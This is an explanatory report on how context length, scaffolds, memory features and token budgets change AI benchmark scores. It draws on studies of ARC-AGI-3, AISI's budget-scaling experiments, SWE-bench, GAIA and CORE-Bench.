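Finally, Du and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the filler, so that only the distance between the relevant text and the question differed. In one task, the model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. Llama's accuracy was 97% with no gap and 47% with a gap of 30,000 tokens, although it was attending to the same words both times. They link this to training, which seems to leave models less able to use information at some distances than at others.

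The effect was much smaller in larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic problems and none on adding up variables. Gemini 2.0 lost about 4 points on multiple-choice questions but gained 6 on the arithmetic problems. This agrees with Adapala's finding that neutral filler didn't reliably harm Gemini's performance. None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the experiments don't show how much length alone affects current ones.

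Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had the model recite the relevant text, then they put the recitation and the question into a new, short prompt. On arithmetic problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard test of finding the answer among many documents.

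Recitation has an advantage over deletion in an evaluation because the model still has to find the relevant text itself. This lets an evaluator reduce the effect of length without removing the search from the test. But a model that recites the wrong passage no longer has the right one in front of it. Du and colleagues left the small open models out of the test with many documents because failures to find the right text made those models do worse than if they had answered directly.

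### When the test is about knowing the rule

Copying the receipt rule into the prompt is fair if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can apply the rule. But if the company has trained a model on its handbook and wants to know whether it learned the rules, copying the rule into the prompt would supply the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary demand to be conceptually separate from the ability under test. Remembering the rule meets that condition when the test measures whether the model can apply the rule, but not when it measures whether the model knows it.

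Many questions test both knowledge and the ability to apply it. If a pharmacy exam asks whether two drugs interact, a table of interactions contains the answer. If it asks for a treatment plan for a patient with kidney disease who already takes five drugs, the table provides only part of what the model needs. A model that scores higher with the table may never have learned the interactions, or may have learned them but failed to recall them. The table would help in either case, so we can't tell which is true from the higher score.

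## How much do scores change when a model can keep its notes and past reasoning?

In a long task, a model often needs something it worked out many steps earlier. If the scaffold hasn't kept it, the model has to work it out again. On one set of puzzle games, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 17.5% with one scaffold and 98.0% with another that preserved more of its earlier work.

### Games without instructions

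The games belong to a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games: 25 public, 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

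The score depends on how many actions the model uses compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished that level, and the level score can't exceed 1.15. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, it gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it is.

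This scoring heavily penalises forgetting. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people, perhaps because it keeps retesting what it has already found out, scores 25%. A model that never gets past the first of six levels scores at most about 5%. Tripling the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean finishing three times as many levels.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1% on the games in its semi-private set: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures for the same models, from before ARC Prize revised the scoring rule.

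### Models that left themselves no notes

The original prompt asked for the next action and ended with the hint "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model that wrote its observations next to its action would see them again later. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the GPT and Gemini models replied with only the action, such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes to use later. In June 2026, ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that context would carry forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

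The early GPT and Gemini scores are therefore hard to interpret. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had already used 160 replays and reasoning traces to try to explain two of the low scores. It found that the models noticed what a key did but not what it was for, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and failed to carry lessons from one level to the next. You would also expect this last failure from a model that had learned the lesson and then lost its notes.

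But lost notes can't explain everything in the replays. In one game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a wrong theory of what a click did, then carried that theory into the second level and stuck to it throughout, even though it didn't work there.

### What the scaffold threw away

The argument about memory became public in July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which surprised the company because the model had finished much longer commercial games, such as Pokémon FireRed. When OpenAI examined some of its attempts, it found that the official scaffold worked like this:

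1. It sent the model the current board along with a record of earlier boards, moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned privately and then replied with a move, sometimes adding a brief note.
3. The scaffold carried out the move and kept the reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI calls this rolling truncation.

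Suppose on its twelfth move, the model works out that a gate opens only while a block rests on a switch. It plans to push the block there in four moves and replies with the first of them. On the next turn, it can see that it moved left, but not why. It has to study the board again, rediscover how the gate works and make a new plan. This uses a lot of tokens, and the model may change course before it finishes any plan.

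Truncation then removes the evidence as well. Each board has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most about 42 boards. By the sixtieth move, the model can no longer see the boards it used to work out the gate. It may have to test the gate again, and the extra moves lower its score.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI noticed that once the model could see its earlier reasoning, it thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction let it keep what it had learned in longer games. OpenAI says a nearly full context window can slightly impair performance, and compaction also kept the window from being nearly full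 for most of the game.

The fall in tokens is good evidence that the model had been redoing work. If the new settings had only given it more room to think, one would expect it to write more. But OpenAI reports only the combined result, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. Memory also wasn't the only obstacle, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

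OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result because it sells the model, and its post recommends its own programming interface, the Responses API, which provides both settings. The post appeared five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that figure with OpenAI's 38.3%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. ARC Prize's original paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder. The comparison between 13.3% and 38.3% doesn't have this problem, because both scores come from the same model playing the same games.

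### The same model with two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran its own comparison on the semi-private games and published it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter scaffold uses the memory features the model's developer designed, which for GPT-6 Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

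| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

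The score varies by 45 points across effort settings with the Standard scaffold, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. The difference between the two scaffolds ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, so even maximum effort didn't make up for the missing memory. An evaluator who had only the Standard results would have greatly underestimated how well Astra can play these games when it keeps its earlier work.

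Reasoning effort still seems to matter when a model has a good memory. Scores with the Provider Adapter were so close to the 100% limit that more effort could barely raise them. But each increase in effort made the whole run cheaper, from about $23,500 with none to $17,300 at maximum, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. On harder games, scores might also differ with effort.

In the bottom row, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the effort set to "none". If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, it had no reasoning to retain, and most of the rise would have to come from compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds.

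With the Standard scaffold, Astra unexpectedly did worse at low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its working in its replies, which the scaffold keeps, while a model at low effort does that work privately and loses it, but this is only a guess. Chance may also have played a part, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score.

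Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both scaffolds, counting public and semi-private games. On these, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Better memory explains only part of the progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold. On the Standard scaffold, without the new memory features, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times the older model's score.

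Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these seem to be each model's best results rather than its Standard ones. The benchmark can hardly distinguish the leading models any more, at least when they have their own memory features.

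### Which score counts

ARC Prize used one minimal interface for two reasons. Companies' models are easier to compare when none of them gets special treatment. The interface also leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, keeping good notes is part of the ability the benchmark measures.

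ARC Prize also worried that scores with a clever scaffold would reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tested the scaffolds on the rest. Strategies that worked well on some games didn't carry over to others. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

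OpenAI replied that no score measures a model in isolation, because the scaffold and its settings always affect the result. It trains its models to reason privately and to see that reasoning again on later turns, and they work the same way in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. A scaffold that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that OpenAI didn't train them for and few customers would choose. OpenAI's argument is convincing if the goal is to learn how well the product will work.

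The two organisations disagree about what the test is meant to measure. If choosing what to write down is part of the ability being tested, the Standard score is the right one, and retained reasoning spares the model part of the test. If the test is meant to measure how well a model learns the rules of a new game, having to write everything down is a task demand, and the Standard score is too low.

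The comparison with people supports OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move without one. Under the Standard scaffold, models could do this only if they had written their reasons down. The original interface also somewhat favoured companies whose models write out their reasoning in their replies. The Decoder reports a further complaint that ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's already offered.

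But the Provider Adapter makes it harder to compare companies, because each developer designs its own memory features and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. A higher score could come from better learning by the model or better summarising by the service.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In a statement reported by The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, and retained reasoning and compaction both qualify. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both scores and label each with the scaffold used.

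### A complete record and code to search it

Compaction saves space by dropping details, and one that seems unimportant on move 20 may matter on move 200. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same Duke group that had worked with ARC Prize before the launch, instead tested a scaffold that writes every move, plan and resulting board to a file. The model can search the file with code, so it doesn't have to fit the whole history into its context window.

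The comparison agent was similar but had no file containing the complete record. It could still run code and save its own notes. On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the complete record and 24.0% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 also did better with the record, and the gains across the three models ranged from 15.7 to 21 points.

Several further tests suggest that the record helped by lowering the load on memory:

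- Fox and colleagues wiped the agent's own files before every call to the model. GPT-5.5 lost about 4 points without the record but almost nothing with it (40.7% instead of 41.2%).
- They made compaction start at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. Without the record, the score fell. With it, the score was 44.3%, which is no worse than before.
- On two games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, both agents did well. On a game called m0r0, where it doesn't, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the record and averaged 34.2% without it.

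A similar pattern appeared in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times in a row, with or without a complete record that carried over from each game to the next. The record made only a modest difference in the first game. Over all five games, the agent's best score averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it. This would be expected if the benefit comes from remembering earlier games, because the agent has none to remember in the first.

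A complete record is of little use to a model that can't search it, though, because the files could reach 320,000 lines. When GPT-5.5 could only open and read the record, it scored 23.1% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly less than the agent that had no record but a full set of tools. Adding a text-search tool raised the score to 27.2%, and adding the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. With the full set of tools, which also let the model write and edit files, it scored 41.2%.

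The models also used code to work out their moves, not just to search the record. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulation of the game and a program that tried out possible routes, some of them more than 50 moves long. Astra did similar things when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go.

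ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and notes that its human testers couldn't run code. That is a good reason not to compare GPT-5.5's 41.2% with a human score, but it doesn't affect the 17-point gain from adding the record, because GPT-5.5 could run code in both conditions.

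## How much do token budgets and agent scaffolds change measured capability?

Most evaluations set a token budget, which limits how much a model may read and write in one attempt, and many accept only one answer. A model may therefore fail a task it could have completed with more tokens or a second try, even if its scaffold preserves all of its earlier work. Raising these limits adds more than 10 points to scores on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others, and changing the scaffold has equally uneven effects.

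### Larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a large experiment on budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Claude and GPT models on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, each attempt went like this:

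1. The model worked in a simple loop with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.
2. The scaffold used compaction whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.
3. After submitting an answer, the model could revise it or try something else, up to 999 times. In one condition it learned whether each answer was right. In the other it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer.
4. The attempt ended when the model learned that it was right, used up its budget or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

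The researchers made five attempts at each task in each condition and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first got the answer right, so they could calculate the score at any smaller budget. The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget and at the full budget, averaged over models and conditions. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by log₁₀(full budget / usual budget).

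| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
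| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench understates the effect of budget, because the full budget was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. Scores were rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath, though this rate is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, however, seem insensitive to budget in this setup. All six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens, and giving them 600 times as many made almost no difference.

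The FrontierMath result is also uncertain. The test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving one or two more problems. The gain also varied widely between models.

AISI's cybersecurity results show the effect of budgets more clearly. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

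AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of between 5 and 6 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens could conclude that such a model was far from dangerous. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, all ten models that attempted AISI's 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are probably too low.

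A 50-million-token attempt cost AISI only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if attempts at a small budget cost $1 each and 2% succeed, each success costs $50. If attempts at a medium budget cost $5 and 25% succeed, each success costs $20. If attempts at a large budget cost $20 and 30% succeed, each success costs about $67. The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do would still need the large one.

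### Why more tokens help

A larger budget lets a model carry out more steps, which lowers task load. It also gives the model more chances to find a good idea or recover from a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues' records of how attempts ended help separate these two effects.

On Terminal-Bench, 34% of attempts without feedback used up all their tokens, and many of those attempts may have needed more. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens wouldn't have helped those attempts unless something also prompted the model to try a different approach.

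Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks. The best result beat the first submission by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether it was right had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no reliable difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

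Even without feedback, these scores are generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Feedback may inflate scores further by giving the model information it might not have in real use.

An evaluator can also split the budget between several fresh attempts. With ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens, the chance that at least one succeeded was 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.7% for one long attempt. Splitting doesn't help much if each attempt is too short to finish a hard problem. On FrontierMath, it added only 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did worse.

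### A fixed budget and a moving target

Token budgets can affect comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Suppose an old and a new model both solve 20% of a benchmark with a million tokens, but with ten million the old one solves 22% and the new one 40%. A test that stops at a million tokens would show no progress between them.

McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this pattern. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earliest, while newer ones generally kept improving. To see what had changed, the researchers looked at individual tasks on six benchmarks, counting a task as solvable for a model only if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more solvable tasks on all six benchmarks. They also solved these tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and with fewer tokens on four.

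The last result has the opposite effect, because a model that needs fewer tokens loses less when the budget is small. Newer models also tended to benefit less from splitting the budget between attempts, and on two benchmarks they benefited less from repeated submission because they were more often right the first time. So a fixed budget can understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones, but mainly on tasks that reward a long search.

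### Three scaffolds on the same questions

McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold constant. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied it while keeping the questions the same. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, three times each, with three scaffolds:

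- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
- Planner-Actor-Rater has the model plan subtasks, carry them out and review its progress in separate roles.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then start afresh with the plan and tools.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions. The last column leaves out runs in which the software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's service. This defect mostly affected Claude models using the two scaffolds with planning.

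| Model | Gap, all runs (points) | Gap without affected runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted before running the tests that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions, once the affected runs were left out. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap and GPT-5.5, another leading model, had the smallest, so the results count against a general rule in either direction.

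We can't attribute the 28-point gap for Opus to planning alone. The defect occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page. If questions that needed this were harder than average, leaving out the failed runs made the planning scaffolds look better than they were. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools as each other, and Opus gained about equally from both, so most of its gap is between scaffolds with different tools.

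Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons can plan without a scaffold prompting it to, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 were never completed, so half of the combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty are missing runs.

### Running the same test again

A score difference between two scaffolds is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects, in three scaffolds that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

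On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, and switching to another model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

A single run can give a misleading comparison of scaffolds. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

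There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode's effect on the other.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found similarly small differences with two models, three scaffolds and 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and most of those differences could have been due to chance. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

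That ratio may partly reflect how the scaffolds count tokens. By Vats and Golev's figures, Goose used only about 700 tokens per turn with one of the models, very few for an agent that normally has to reread its instructions and history every turn. They also mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the developer's prices, and found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) also reports that the choice of scaffold had little effect on accuracy across 100 tasks, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex easily cost twice as much as simpler scaffolds.

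### When the scaffold suits the model

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found little or no benefit from running models in their developers' own products instead of METR's general scaffolds. METR ran the test because people often suspected that its scaffolds held models back, and developers train their models to work with their own products. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple loop as in Claude Code. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's scaffold, and probably slightly worse. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

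METR suggests that the products have less of an advantage in its tests because their designers expect a person to check in. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered to do more work, though there was no user to respond.

Results were very different on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) says the benchmark's team first reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then tried the same model in Claude Code.

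| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so the differences for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 could be chance. The 36-point difference for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be chance. The team guesses that Anthropic tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the second guess is right, CORE-Agent itself became a task demand for the stronger models.

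Carlini also found grading errors. For example, the tests had rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and one task had become impossible because its data was no longer online. Fixing these problems raised the score from 78% to 95% without any change to how the model worked. The errors had gone unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

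*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a similar gap between Codex and Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus-2, while its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 52.1% and 37.4%. For the older GPT-5, the gap was 25 points.

This seems to contradict METR's finding that GPT-5 did no better in Codex, but METR compared Codex with a different scaffold on different tasks. The most likely explanation is that Terminus-2 suits GPT models poorly, and that Codex is no better than other scaffolds that suit them well. Claude models did about as well or better in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own reports, which also suggests that the problem is the fit between model and scaffold.

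Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also reports that changing the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Epoch, a research group that runs many benchmarks, recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product to find out how much they can do.

Sometimes a model fits a scaffold so poorly that it can't operate the tools at all. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported for Epoch that some models of the time often failed to call the tools correctly, which was enough to fail a task. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Because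 all three changed at once, the rise doesn't show which of them had been holding models back.

### How much of this is load?

A scaffold can change a score in at least four ways, and only some of them involve load. It may provide better tools, such as a browser or a file editor, manage the model's memory differently, use different rules for when to stop, or match the model's training. If GPT-5 does badly at the command line because it was trained to edit files another way, the command line is a task demand, but it doesn't give the model more to keep track of.

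Stopping rules probably explain part of OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the maximum and reran the 73 affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although the increase could be due to chance. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose tended to give up when stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

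*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of memory. It compares two versions of one scaffold. The first gave the model the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up, and also stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also improved without further adjustment. Some of the gain may come from the interventions against stalling rather than from memory.

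A window of 20,480 tokens is also about a tenth of the smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. Memory management seems to matter less with a larger window. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window in 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest tasks when it used mini-SWE-agent, which never shortened the conversation. But most of those attempts were at tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds, which do shorten the conversation, so shortening it probably would not have saved most of those attempts.

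This helps explain why memory made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, but little difference on ordinary bug fixes. Better memory can only help when the model needs something the scaffold has discarded, and an agent fixing a bug can usually reopen the file.

Reasoning may make up for a simple scaffold in a similar way. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two full products. The test had only 45 tasks, so this could be chance. If it isn't, switching reasoning off probably made the scaffolds matter more than usual in Starace's tests.

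### Published studies under weak conditions

Evaluators at AISI and METR check whether their settings limit a model's performance, but many academic studies use older models and don't report their settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks.

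The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on this index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The median gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which model they choose, so the median for all papers could be higher.

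The index measures how capable the tested models were, so this gap does not include any loss caused by a small token budget or an unsuitable scaffold. Readers often cannot estimate that loss. Of 524 papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode and had full text available, only 111 stated whether it was on. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A paper reporting that AI fails at diagnosis may have tested a small model with its reasoning mode off and no access to a search engine.

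## How can an evaluator tell missing competence from failure caused by load?

A model may score higher under a lighter load because something else changed too, such as the question becoming clearer or a correct guess becoming more likely. Researchers use five main designs to narrow down the cause.

| Design | Evidence that load caused the failure | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the load but keep the tested content the same | The score falls as the load grows | The score is low even under a light load |
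| Load only items that the model solves alone | The model starts to fail them | The model still solves them |
| Add a control of equal length that gives no help | Support raises the score more than the control does | The control raises the score just as much |
| Read the errors | The model makes scattered slips or never reaches an answer | The model follows the same wrong rule under any load |
| Look inside the model | The model has the needed information but answers wrongly | The information is missing even under a light load |

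### The same knowledge tested in two ways

Hu and Frank applied the first design to language models. In earlier experiments, models had scored lower when a test had more demands. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether less capable models lose the most, as younger children do. A weak model that lacks an ability should do badly however you test it, but one that has the ability and struggles with the demands should score higher when the demands are lower.

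They tested four abilities, each in two ways:

| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the probability of the right word directly |
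| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one problem that has a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. A typical grammar item pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

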